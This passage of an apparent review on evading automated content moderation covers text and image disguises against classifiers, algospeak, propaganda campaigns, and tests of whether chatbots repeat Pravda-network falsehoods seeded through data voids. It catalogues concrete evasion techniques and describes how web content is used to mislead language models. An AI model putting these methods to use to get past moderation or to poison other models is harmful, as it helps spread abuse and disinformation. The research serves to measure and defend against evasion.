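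Large platforms don't necessarily use the moderation services that companies sell, and websites that buy one add their own thresholds, word lists, account rules and staff. Jigsaw, for example, advised customers against letting Perspective remove comments without human review. EvoHarmBench also differs from a real platform, because Jian and colleagues gave general language models moderation instructions that the researchers had written themselves.

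A platform can be stronger or weaker than a test of its moderation interface alone suggests. Twitch banned the researchers' accounts and apparently removed some slurs before they reached AutoMod, and a test of AutoMod alone would have missed both. Other websites can be weaker because they set a high threshold to avoid complaints or have too few moderators to read what the service flags.

Services also change without notice. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting customers stay on an older version. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* reports that when other researchers rescored a standard collection of unedited text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 changed the other way, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. A test that scored the original texts before the update and the altered versions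 after it would have made an attack look highly successful even if the attack did nothing.

Changes aren't always this large. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments about three months later and got consistent results. But they describe their audit as a snapshot, and OpenAI has since introduced a new moderation model. The Twitch results are almost two years old, and at the time of the audit Twitch was already testing a version of its filter that learns from moderators' decisions.

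The best protection against changes in the service between tests is to resubmit the unaltered posts whenever the altered ones are tested. Gröndahl and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that the unaltered sentences scored 0.94 on average, up from 0.85 in 2017. The 2017 alterations still lowered the score by 0.22, but comparing the altered sentences' new scores with the original 2017 scores would have shown a drop of only 0.13.

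## Records of how users evade moderation

Researchers or their programs produced most of the altered posts in laboratory studies and tests of services. Other researchers look for disguises in posts that people have already published. This can reveal which methods people actually use, but only if the researchers can tell a disguise from an accident.

It is often hard to tell whether a user altered a word to evade moderation. Someone who writes "Plaese like and share" may be trying to get past a filter or just typing too fast. Someone who writes "Pleeease" may just be begging, and "pls" is ordinary slang. A classifier may misclassify posts containing any of these spellings, but only those meant to evade a filter show how people adapt to moderation.

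### Ten kinds of alteration on Facebook

Facebook shows engagement bait, meaning posts that beg for likes or comments, to fewer people. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) lists ten ways of altering text that can hide such requests. The team, most of whom worked at Facebook, drew the list from earlier research and public Facebook posts.

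Three of the ten techniques insert a space, an invisible space or another character between the letters of a word. Two replace letters with look-alikes, either single characters or groups of symbols. Of the other five, one scatters punctuation through a word, one scatters spaces through it, one swaps neighbouring letters, one introduces typos from hitting the wrong key, and one repeats and drops vowels.

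Bhalerao and colleagues included both deliberate and accidental changes to words because they wanted a classifier that could cope with either. Putting an invisible space between every letter is deliberate, whereas swapped letters and wrong keys are the most familiar typing errors. The researchers don't report how often people make each kind of change. In their tests, a program altered every word of more than two letters, which few people would do to a post they wanted others to read. Their list is therefore a good catalogue of possible changes, but it doesn't show which ones are common.

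### Human and machine misspellings

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, searched more than 18 million texts for unusual spellings that people had written. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike, treats symbols that look like letters as letters, and keeps spellings that differ by only a few characters. For example, it would match "republikan" with "republican". The resulting collection contains more than 600,000 spellings.

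The researchers then checked whether people use the misspellings that automated attacks produce. They generated every variant of certain offensive words that ANTHRO and three older attacks could produce. The older attacks included TextBugger, which imitates typing errors, and VIPER, which adds accents to letters. The table shows how many of the variants appeared in real comments.

| Method | Variants of 5 words, used by at least 50 people on Reddit | Variants of over 3,000 words, found in 34 million online news comments |
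|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | 11,000 of 152,000 (7.1%) |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 25 of 19,000 (0.1%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 (0%) | 51 of 19,000 (0.3%) |
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | 16,000 of 29,000 (55.7%) |

The Reddit test covered five very common swear words, while the news test covered thousands of words, many of them presumably rare. TextBugger's drop from 51.6 to 7.1 percent therefore doesn't mean that Reddit users misspell more than people who comment on news.

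Comparing the methods within one column makes more sense, although ANTHRO had an advantage. All its spellings came from human writing, including comments on Reddit and news sites, so many were likely to appear there again. TextBugger produced about 11,000 spellings that people use in news comments, not far short of ANTHRO's 16,000, but it also produced some 141,000 that nobody in the collection had written.

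Human spellings weren't clearly better than TextBugger's at fooling classifiers. Averaged over three tasks, ANTHRO, which uses human spellings, changed 75 percent of BERT's correct decisions and 85 percent of RoBERTa's, while TextBugger changed 83 and 79 percent. (The paper's headline rates of 83 and 91 percent are for the two methods combined.) Human spellings held up better against a spelling corrector, which lowered ANTHRO's average success rate by 7.5 percentage points and TextBugger's by 14.7.

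When crowd workers and professional annotators compared two altered versions of the same comment, they tended to judge ANTHRO's as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. This comparison shows only which version is better, and both may still have lost some of the meaning.

The annotators said they thought a person had written ANTHRO's versions partly because they looked like genuine typos. Some probably were, since ANTHRO has no information about why anyone chose a spelling. It also collects jibes such as "democRATs", which a writer may want everyone to notice. The 600,000 spellings are therefore a record of unusual writing, of which an unknown share are attempts at evasion.

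In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) had crowd workers check ANTHRO's spellings. They took comments from Civil Comments and replaced the word that mattered most to a BERT classifier with one of these spellings. They then showed the workers the 2,120 resulting sentences alongside the originals. They dropped 413 because of unreliable answers, and the workers approved 1,339 of the rest. The workers were more likely to reject spellings with missing letters or added symbols than those with odd capitals.

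The check removed bad matches, which occur because ANTHRO can treat different words that sound alike, such as "maim" and "mam", as versions of the same word. People wrote each of the spellings, but not the finished sentences. Ye and colleagues deliberately picked more of the rarer kinds of spelling, so NoisyHate can't show which kinds are common.

Such collections also go out of date. In earlier research, a sentence containing "idiiot" scored 0.20 for toxicity on Perspective. When Ye and colleagues tested it again in 2022, it scored 0.88.

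### Pictures of text

Before testing how well moderation services read pictures of text, Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each of 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba was toxic and whether someone had altered it to get past moderation. A majority said yes to both for 240 images, which were the source of the 21 methods of disguise used in the tests.

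Scribbling over the text was by far the most common method, appearing in 46 percent of the 240 images. Reversing the order of the text and blurring it came next, at about 15 percent each. Seven of the 21 methods appeared in only one image each. The average results of the later tests give these rare methods as much weight as scribbling, which worked much less well than the average method.

The annotators had to guess intent from the picture alone. A scribble might hide a name, and mirrored text might come from a phone's front camera. EvoHarmBench's posts are better evidence of intent because they had escaped moderation on real platforms before users reported them.

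### Advertisers on Tieba and Weibo

Intent is less in doubt when a picture advertises something the platform forbids. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic adverts on Tieba, a Chinese forum site, and Weibo, a microblogging service, both of which ban pornography. Between March and August 2018, they collected 4.04 million images from popular forums and from comments on widely followed accounts.

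An advert needs contact details, so their program, Malèna, first looked for text or a QR code. An advert also has to attract customers, so some of the sexual content must stay recognisable. To find it, Malèna examined each person in the picture separately, which reduced the effect of any disguise elsewhere. It then ran the picture through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept it if at least one of them missed it. This left 4,353 images, about one in 930.

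In a trial on 250 such adverts and 250 other images, Malèna detected 85 percent of the adverts but wrongly flagged 21 of the others. At that rate, it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms in the full collection. Either the trial images were unusually difficult, or the researchers removed many mistakes to reach the 4,353 adverts they describe as confirmed.

The disguises were easy to see. Almost half of the images had added specks or other noise, about a third were partly covered, a quarter were at an angle and a fifth were blurred. Much laboratory research on images focuses instead on changes so small that people barely notice them. Yuan and colleagues searched their collection for high-quality images of this kind that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna wasn't missing them, they made 200 to fool Yahoo's detector, and Malèna caught 196. The advertisers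 apparently didn't need invisible changes, since customers can put up with a grainy picture.

Of the 4,353 images, 36 percent got past all four detectors, and each detector caught between 29 and 40 percent. These figures understate the detectors' performance, because Malèna had already discarded every image that all four caught.

Most of the images advertised pornographic videos, websites or apps, and a few advertised gambling, drugs or items for video games. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 different images over three months, and 1,238 of those were versions of a single picture. The QR codes in the images led to at least seven sexual apps. With about one account for each image, the campaign could keep running even if it lost most of its accounts. By the end of August, Baidu had banned or deleted 89 percent of the Tieba accounts in the study, while 85 percent of the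 Weibo accounts were still active. Some of the accounts had been hijacked from ordinary users. The paper's introduction gives a count of 1,676 hijacked accounts, but its detailed analysis confirms only 377.

The people behind the apps and websites presumably profited, but the amounts are unknown because the researchers traced contact details and links, not payments. Some advertisers seem to have avoided making their own disguised pictures by taking a rival's and erasing the contact details.

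The researchers also checked 80,000 images from popular tweets and found only six such adverts. They suggest that China's stricter rules give advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. If so, the amount of evasion on a platform depends partly on how much the platform forbids and how thoroughly it enforces its rules.

### Creators who say they broke no rule

Many people who use algospeak say their posts were acceptable without it. In interviews in the summer of 2022, 19 TikTok creators said they turned to coded language after TikTok removed or restricted videos they believed were within its rules. Several made videos about sex education, LGBTQ life or sexual assault. One said that TikTok had taken down a video for harassment because it contained the written word "harassment", and that partly disguising the word avoided the problem.

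The creators adapted to whatever they thought TikTok was checking. Most respelled words in captions and on-screen text, but some also whispered sensitive words or replaced them with gestures. They found new words such as "unalive" more effective than respellings. Fillies and colleagues later found much the same with language models. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon learns to recognize a respelling and people move on to new codes, images or gestures.

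According to *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023), TikTok's creator fund was open only to people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views. Creators could therefore lose money if TikTok quietly showed their videos to fewer people, a practice known as shadowbanning, even if it removed none of them. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the resulting caution "linguistic self-censorship". She told the Illinois News Bureau that TikTok's practices disproportionately affect people who are already marginalised.

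These accounts are good evidence of why people use coded words, but weaker evidence of what TikTok did. Creators rarely know why a video failed, and one with few views may simply have been unpopular. According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), users often blame both removals and low reach on "the algorithm".

Still, tests of other services make the complaints plausible. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often flagged neutral mentions of minority groups, and Shukla and colleagues found that Twitch's AutoMod blocked most of the supportive statements they sent it. If TikTok makes similar mistakes, many of its users' coded words protect posts that should be allowed anyway.

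People also disguise their writing for reasons unrelated to a platform's rules. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that some do it to avoid surveillance under repressive governments, and that tools for undoing disguises could expose them. Others do it out of habit. In The DePaulia's *Dodging the algorithm*, a student columnist admits to using algospeak without noticing. This is only one person's experience, but it illustrates how people can keep using a word after they stop fearing moderation.

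### Vaccine opponents and eating-disorder communities

Some people use the same methods to spread content that platforms have good reason to restrict. *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation* (Moran, Grasso and Koltai, 2022) examines Instagram posts and temporary "stories" by opponents of vaccination, who respelled vaccine-related words, among other tactics. *Why are anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram using the “Let’s Get Vaccinated” stickers?* (Carter, 2022) reports that some opponents of vaccination added Instagram's pro-vaccine stickers to their posts and claimed that this helped them avoid moderation.

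In this research, a folk theory is a belief about moderation that users piece together from experience, and it may be wrong. Someone who adds a sticker to a post that Instagram then leaves up may credit the sticker, even if the post would have stayed up without it. Records of such tactics show what people try, but finding out whether the sticker works would require comparing these posts with similar ones that lack it.

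Money is also part of the motive. *Vaccine Misinformation for Profit*, by Moran, Swan and Agajanian, followed three prominent anti-vaccine influencers who had turned misleading health content into a lucrative business. *Memes Save Lives* (Baker and Walsh, 2024) followed three producers of vaccine disinformation on Instagram and Telegram for 12 months and found both commercial and political aims. The producers adapted their memes to each platform and directed people from mainstream platforms to less regulated ones. An Instagram post that only points to a Telegram channel may contain nothing false, so a classifier may be correct to pass it. Both studies chose prominent people, whose followers may have quite different motives.

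Communities that promote eating disorders have been adapting to moderation for longer. In 2012, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced plans to limit such content, and by 2016 researchers were studying how Instagram users altered the spelling of their hashtags. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time.

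Users may also have misspelt words for reasons other than avoiding a filter. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A misspelt hashtag may begin as a way around a ban and remain in use as a sign of membership. People who use it then are altering the word on purpose, but not necessarily to deceive a classifier, so separating deliberate changes from typing errors doesn't fully establish intent.

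By 2026, much of this content had moved to short videos, where the message may not depend on any one word. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, describe a video that shows an empty bowl with the caption "breakfast", a slow song about wanting a perfect body, and a hashtag that also has an innocent meaning. Each part is harmless alone, but members of the community understand the combination. Banning the hashtag would also block its innocent uses. The paper is a proposal for collecting such videos and doesn't estimate how common they are.

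### Evasion that researchers don't know to look for

Each of these collections depends on a search method and misses people who evade it. Shaveet and colleagues point out that even studies of pictures and videos often find their material through hashtags or other text, so posts with little text are underrepresented. Some members of eating-disorder communities leave out hashtags to avoid moderation, which also hides them from researchers.

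ANTHRO finds words that sound like the originals, so it cannot connect "unalive" with "suicide". Malèna relies on finding contact details. In its trial it missed 38 adverts, 26 of them because it failed to detect the text, so the adverts it missed may include some of the best disguised ones.

The TikTok interviews had a similar limit. The researchers found creators by searching for 70 coded words and symbols they already knew, and excluded videos that showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. They had good reasons for this, including the wellbeing of everyone involved, but it meant the creators they interviewed were likely to be making harmless videos. The interviews show that some people use algospeak to protect acceptable posts, but not whether those people are a majority.

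Public collections also leave out posts that platforms block at upload, because only the platforms have records of them. These collections therefore overrepresent disguises that worked, at least for a while.

A random sample of posts would avoid the bias of searching for known tricks, but it would have to be very large. If altered adverts were as common as in the Tieba and Weibo collection, reviewers would have to look through about 93,000 images to find 100 of them. They would also have to recognise disguised content, which coded language is meant to prevent.

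Shaveet and colleagues propose asking people who already understand the codes, such as those recovering from an eating disorder, to send in videos they come across during ordinary browsing. Clinicians would then judge whether the videos promote disordered eating. Collection would be continuous, because research can take more than one or two years to publish and the codes change faster than that. The method could uncover signals that no keyword search would find. But contributors would see only what each platform recommended to them, so their videos still couldn't show how common this content is among all users.

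## Case reports and platform figures on the harm done

A disguised post does harm only if it reaches someone and affects them, for example by upsetting a viewer or costing a buyer money. Collections of disguised posts rarely record these effects. Case reports sometimes do, but they tend to cover incidents large enough to attract an investigator. Platforms publish figures for everything they screen, but they choose what to count.

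### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to figures Facebook released over the following days, fewer than 200 people watched the 17-minute broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and the video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it.

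Up to that point, the failure was an ordinary classifier error. The gunman did nothing to disguise the broadcast, and Facebook said its classifiers missed it because they had too few similar videos to learn from.

Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, so up to 300,000 (a fifth) got onto the site before being removed. The company relied heavily on matching uploads against fingerprints of the video, and it found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It said that a group of people had worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. But other people had filmed the video off a screen, cropped it or taken excerpts from television news, which can also change a perceptual hash. Facebook didn't say how many of the copies that got onto the site came from deliberate evasion.

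It also didn't say how many people watched them. A copy might have had no viewers or thousands, depending on how long it stayed up and where it was posted. The most serious consequence investigators have traced is the footage's influence on later killers. According to the New York attorney general's report on the 2022 attack in Buffalo, in which ten people died, the gunman came across a clip of the Christchurch attack on 4chan, a forum with very little moderation. Posting the clip there didn't require evading a fingerprint match.

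### Flooding the fact-checkers

The people behind Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, targeted the people who do fact-checking. They posted fake news videos and images on social media, then wrote to newsrooms and fact-checkers asking them to verify the material. In June 2024, the Finnish company CheckFirst and the research group Reset Tech described the campaign and counted more than 800 targeted organisations.

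The campaign targets how fact-checkers choose which claims to check. If a fact-checking desk got 20 such requests a day and spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take five hours, more than half of one person's working day, even if every fake were easy to spot. If the desk publishes a debunking, it also tells its own readers about a fake that hardly anyone had seen. The campaign's operators clearly wanted the attention, but the public evidence doesn't show how many other claims went unchecked because of it. Measuring that would require a fact-checker's records of what it turned down before and during the campaign.

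The operation's fakes mostly did badly until early 2025, according to The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025). Its breakthrough was a video, made to look like a report by the entertainment channel E! News, that claimed the American aid agency USAID had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk shared the video on X, which gave the operation an audience that its own accounts had not reached. The video could spread without any classifier failing, because it contained nothing that X forbids outright. With USAID largely dismantled, the operation turned part of its attention to elections in Germany, Poland and other European countries.

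### The Pravda network and the "grooming" of chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers and are awkward to use, the group suggested that they were intended for software, and that the network might be "grooming" language models by filling their training data with propaganda.

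Chatbots that search the web retrieve documents much as automated fact-checkers do, so the laboratory experiments on planted evidence suggest that false documents could mislead them too. Tests of actual chatbots have produced different estimates of how often this happens. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news websites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated such falsehoods in 5 percent of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8 percent, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

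Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. NewsGuard used 15 false stories it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed a story was true or asked for help in spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues found that citations of Pravda sites clustered around narrow subjects that reputable outlets hadn't covered. They attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects on which almost all the available material is propaganda, and saw little sign of successful grooming.

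For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Both models repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 percent of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it and Claude in 28 percent, or about 34 and 20 percent of all answers.

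One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from a plain yes to a statement that no evidence supported the claim. If each question is asked only once, repeating the test could therefore give quite different results.

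The 70 percent figure doesn't conflict with the 5 percent figure, because it applies only to subjects chosen for their lack of good coverage. Both results are consistent with retrieval being weak wherever reliable sources are missing. The same weakness made claims without genuine evidence the easiest targets in the laboratory.

Neither result establishes that anyone intended the failure. When a chatbot links to a page, it has found the page by searching, so the link is weak evidence about its training data. Paywalls may also explain some of the citations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that chatbots often send users to state media because it is free, while much of the Western press is behind paywalls (FDD, 2026). Its argument is about state media in general, not the Pravda network.

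GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list reduced the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the claim as before (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the claims may also have been reaching the model through other pages.

Nobody has measured the effect on users. Only the tester reads an answer given in a test, and the studies include no estimate of how many people ask a chatbot about Volnoye.

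### Storm-1516 and a measure of reach

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign that has spread invented stories in the West since 2023. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports links to Russian military intelligence and accusations of interference in elections in the United States, Germany and Hungary. US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the stories. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025), an analysis of NewsGuard's database, found that influence operations, most prominently Storm-1516, had overtaken Russia's official state media as the main source of false claims about the war in Ukraine.

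The method is called narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering. The operators place a story somewhere obscure, perhaps on a website made to look like a Western newspaper. They then pass it through increasingly respectable-looking sources until real people share it without knowing where it came from. Viginum, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, followed 77 of the stories and found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading. It found no widespread use of bot networks, but NewsGuard lists bot accounts among the campaign's tools, so the two disagree at least on emphasis.

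It's hard to find a point where a screening model failed. The stories were new, so platforms had nothing to match them against. They contained no slurs or threats for a classifier to catch. A fact-checking system would have found no reliable page about, say, a yacht that the Ukrainian president never bought. The accounts that spread the stories belonged to real people whose followers had chosen to follow them.

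The operators do take precautions against being found out by people, but these make no difference to a classifier. In an article for Lawfare, members of the team that identified the campaign describe a staged video aimed at supporters of Donald Trump. The men in it wear masks and uniforms without unit markings, and no landmark gives away the location. These precautions prevent a journalist from working out where the video was filmed.

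Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, have made the best attempt so far to measure the campaign's reach. They took 11 false stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife bought luxuries such as a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned these brands and the president together before, so a count of posts on X containing both would capture most discussion of a story. For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the release week and the four weeks after:

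share of posts in week j = the story's usual share + Bⱼ + error.

Bⱼ is the average change in week j. It measures the story's effect as long as nothing else happened at the same time to make people connect Zelenskyy with, for example, Cartier.

| | Before release | First week | Second week | Third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts on X about Zelenskyy that mention the story | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 1% | – |
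| Share of Google searches about Zelenskyy that mention the story | about 0% | over 5% | 2.5% | just under 1% |

Posts about Zelenskyy averaged about 75,000 a day, so 7.5 percent of an ordinary week would be roughly 39,000 posts. The share rose for all 11 stories, and for some it reached 10 or 20 percent.

The researchers also used a language model to sort 40,000 posts by whether they implied that Zelenskyy was corrupt. The proportion implying corruption rose from 10 to about 17 percent in the week of a release, so the stories seem to have added to existing talk of corruption instead of displacing it. The true proportions were probably higher, because the model missed about 42 percent of the corruption posts that human coders found, and most of the posts it flagged were flagged correctly.

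These effects are large, but the study measured only what people wrote and searched for. The keyword count includes the paid influencers' own posts and posts that mocked or debunked a story, and someone who googles "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be checking a claim they already doubt. The choice of stories also matters, because investigators have attributed at least 65 stories to Storm-1516 in this period, and the 11 in the study share a theme and have unusually distinctive keywords. If a story drew little attention, investigators may never have attributed it to anyone.

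Warren and colleagues argue that the campaign doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Earlier research on foreign influence looked for effects on votes and attitudes and found none. But legislators pay attention to what their supporters talk about, and a politician who sees a story everywhere may conclude that voters believe it. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill said that any marketing company would celebrate such a share of the conversation. That is a fair comparison for attention, but the study did not measure whether any policy changed.

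Other counts of reach are even weaker evidence of readership. A false story under Politico's name, which blamed Europe for Russia's ban on Armenian tomatoes, appeared in eighteen languages within 29 hours, according to DFRLab's *Russia banned Armenian tomatoes. A fake Politico story blamed Europe* (2026). A campaign with machine translation and coordinated accounts can spread a story that widely before anyone outside the campaign has read it.

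### What operators use AI for

OpenAI regularly bans ChatGPT accounts that it links to covert propaganda, and it describes what their owners were doing. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation. The report does not describe anyone in either operation using ChatGPT to get a post past a classifier.

The Russian operators worked in Latin America through a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, apparently run by a fictional woman called Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), they also used it to fabricate leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Local employees, apparently unaware of who they worked for, produced much of the center's published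 research themselves.

Some of the fakes got noticed. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a war criminal. Both the Peruvian and the Polish press ran stories about the email.

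The Iranian operators polished long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and pitched them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of them. The operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got hardly any likes or replies.

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Low categories cover material that stays among the operators' own accounts, and higher ones cover material that spreads to several platforms, then to the news media and beyond.

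| Operation | Year | Rating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia | 2024 | 2 or lower | Little engagement |
| Russian "International Burke Institute" | 2026 | Low 3 | Few views of typical posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Iranian comments | 2026 | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| Iranian articles | 2026 | 4 | Almost 100 articles in real outlets |
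| Russian "Social Research Center" | 2026 | 5 | Press coverage and official denials |

(The 2024 ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) and the Burke Institute's from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).)

The 5 is the highest rating OpenAI has given, but the scale measures where a story appeared, not how many people saw or believed it. Fact-checks and denials count as evidence for the rating, but a campaign can seek out fact-checks, as Operation Overload did, and a ministry may deny a rumour that few citizens have heard. The operators' own reports are no better as evidence, because OpenAI found that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

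The low ratings have their own bias, because OpenAI can examine only operations that used its models and that it caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Still, the pattern is consistent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that, of the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. A China-linked campaign against American data centres, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), showed no sign of meaningful spread beyond its own posts, even though many people were already angry about the subject.

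Two years earlier, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, explained in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helps with volume and translation, but an operation still has to get its material in front of people in a credible way. Moderation makes that harder, though people's lack of interest is apparently a bigger obstacle.

### What a 93 percent detection rate leaves out

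Case reports can't show how often evasion succeeds overall, because they cover only incidents that someone noticed. Platforms have much broader data. They most often quote the proactive rate, which is the share of violating posts they acted on that their systems found before any user reported them.

Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break the rules. Automated systems find 700, users report another 50, and 250 go unnoticed. The proactive rate is 700 out of 750, or 93 percent, although the systems found only 70 percent of all the violations.

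The proactive rate excludes the 250 unnoticed posts, and posts that successfully evade detection end up in that group. Suppose people learn to disguise 200 of the posts that the systems used to find, and users report only 10 of those 200. The systems now find 500 posts and users report 60.

| | Before the disguises | After the disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Found automatically | 700 | 500 |
| Reported by users | 50 | 60 |
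| Unnoticed | 250 | 440 |
| Proactive rate | 93% | 89% |
| Share of violations the systems found | 70% | 50% |

The number of unnoticed posts has risen by three quarters, while the proactive rate has fallen by four percentage points. If user reports also dropped to a total of 10, the rate would rise to 98 percent.

In 2021 Facebook reported a proactive rate of about 97 percent for hate speech. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed that year contained an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on its site. The two figures can both be right because the proactive rate covers only the posts a platform acts on. If a platform acts on 40 of 1,000 hateful posts, and its systems found 39 of those before users reported them, its proactive rate is 97.5 percent even though it acted on only 4 percent of the hateful posts.

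### Prevalence and its margin of error

Facebook answered that people should look instead at prevalence, the share of all content views that are of violating content. To estimate it, the company has reviewers judge the content shown in a random sample of views. In mid-2021 it put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05 percent, or 5 views in 10,000.

Prevalence is a much better measure of harm. It includes posts that every automated system missed, and it gives more weight to posts that more people saw. A platform could miss 95 percent of hateful posts and still have a low prevalence if most of the missed posts had few viewers or its ranking system had pushed them down.

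This measure has three weaknesses in tracking evasion. Reviewers who don't know a code may miss the same posts as the classifier. A low average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Five views in 10,000 might mean that everyone sees an occasional insult, or that members of one eating-disorder community see mostly harmful posts. Finally, a small percentage can still be a large number of views. On a service with a billion views a day, five in 10,000 is 500,000 a day.

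Sampling error also matters. If 0.05 percent of views were of violating posts, a sample of 100,000 views would contain about 50 violations, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 14 either way. If a tenth of those violating views were of disguised posts, the sample would contain about five. Even if disguised posts doubled, the platform could easily mistake the increase for noise.

The published figures don't separate posts the classifier missed because someone altered them from posts it would have missed anyway. A platform could learn more by drawing a larger sample and having reviewers note whether each violating post seemed deliberately disguised.

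### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by EU language, which should help with complaints like the one from the Meta employees who said the company's AI systems worked poorly in languages other than English.

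Reported error rates can miss wrongful removals that are never reversed. Meta, for one, has reported the share of automated removals that it later reversed. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of the affected users appeal and 16 win, the reported error rate is 1.6 percent, while the true rate is 10 percent. A platform could lower its reported rate by making appeals harder.

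A rate of this kind does not measure evasion, because a post that gets through is never removed and its author has no reason to appeal. It could reflect the opposite kind of attack, in which someone tricks a moderation system into removing acceptable posts, but only if the victims appeal. To measure missed violations, a platform would have to check a random sample of the posts its systems left up. As with prevalence, the sample would have to be very large for rare violations, and many times larger to give separate estimates for each language.

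So a low reported error rate and a high proactive rate are both compatible with widespread evasion. They're also compatible with hardly any.

### How much of the harm depends on evasion

People who think evasion does serious damage can cite the Christchurch attack, after which altered copies of the video kept getting past moderation while the victims' families were still waiting for news. They can also cite the advertisers on Tieba and Weibo, who kept disguising pictures for months and probably would have stopped if this brought in no customers.

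The record of political influence campaigns supports sceptics of the harm. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian accounts that tried to influence the 2016 American election through Twitter and found that 1 percent of users received 70 percent of the exposures. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign propaganda but considers its influence on public opinion an open question.

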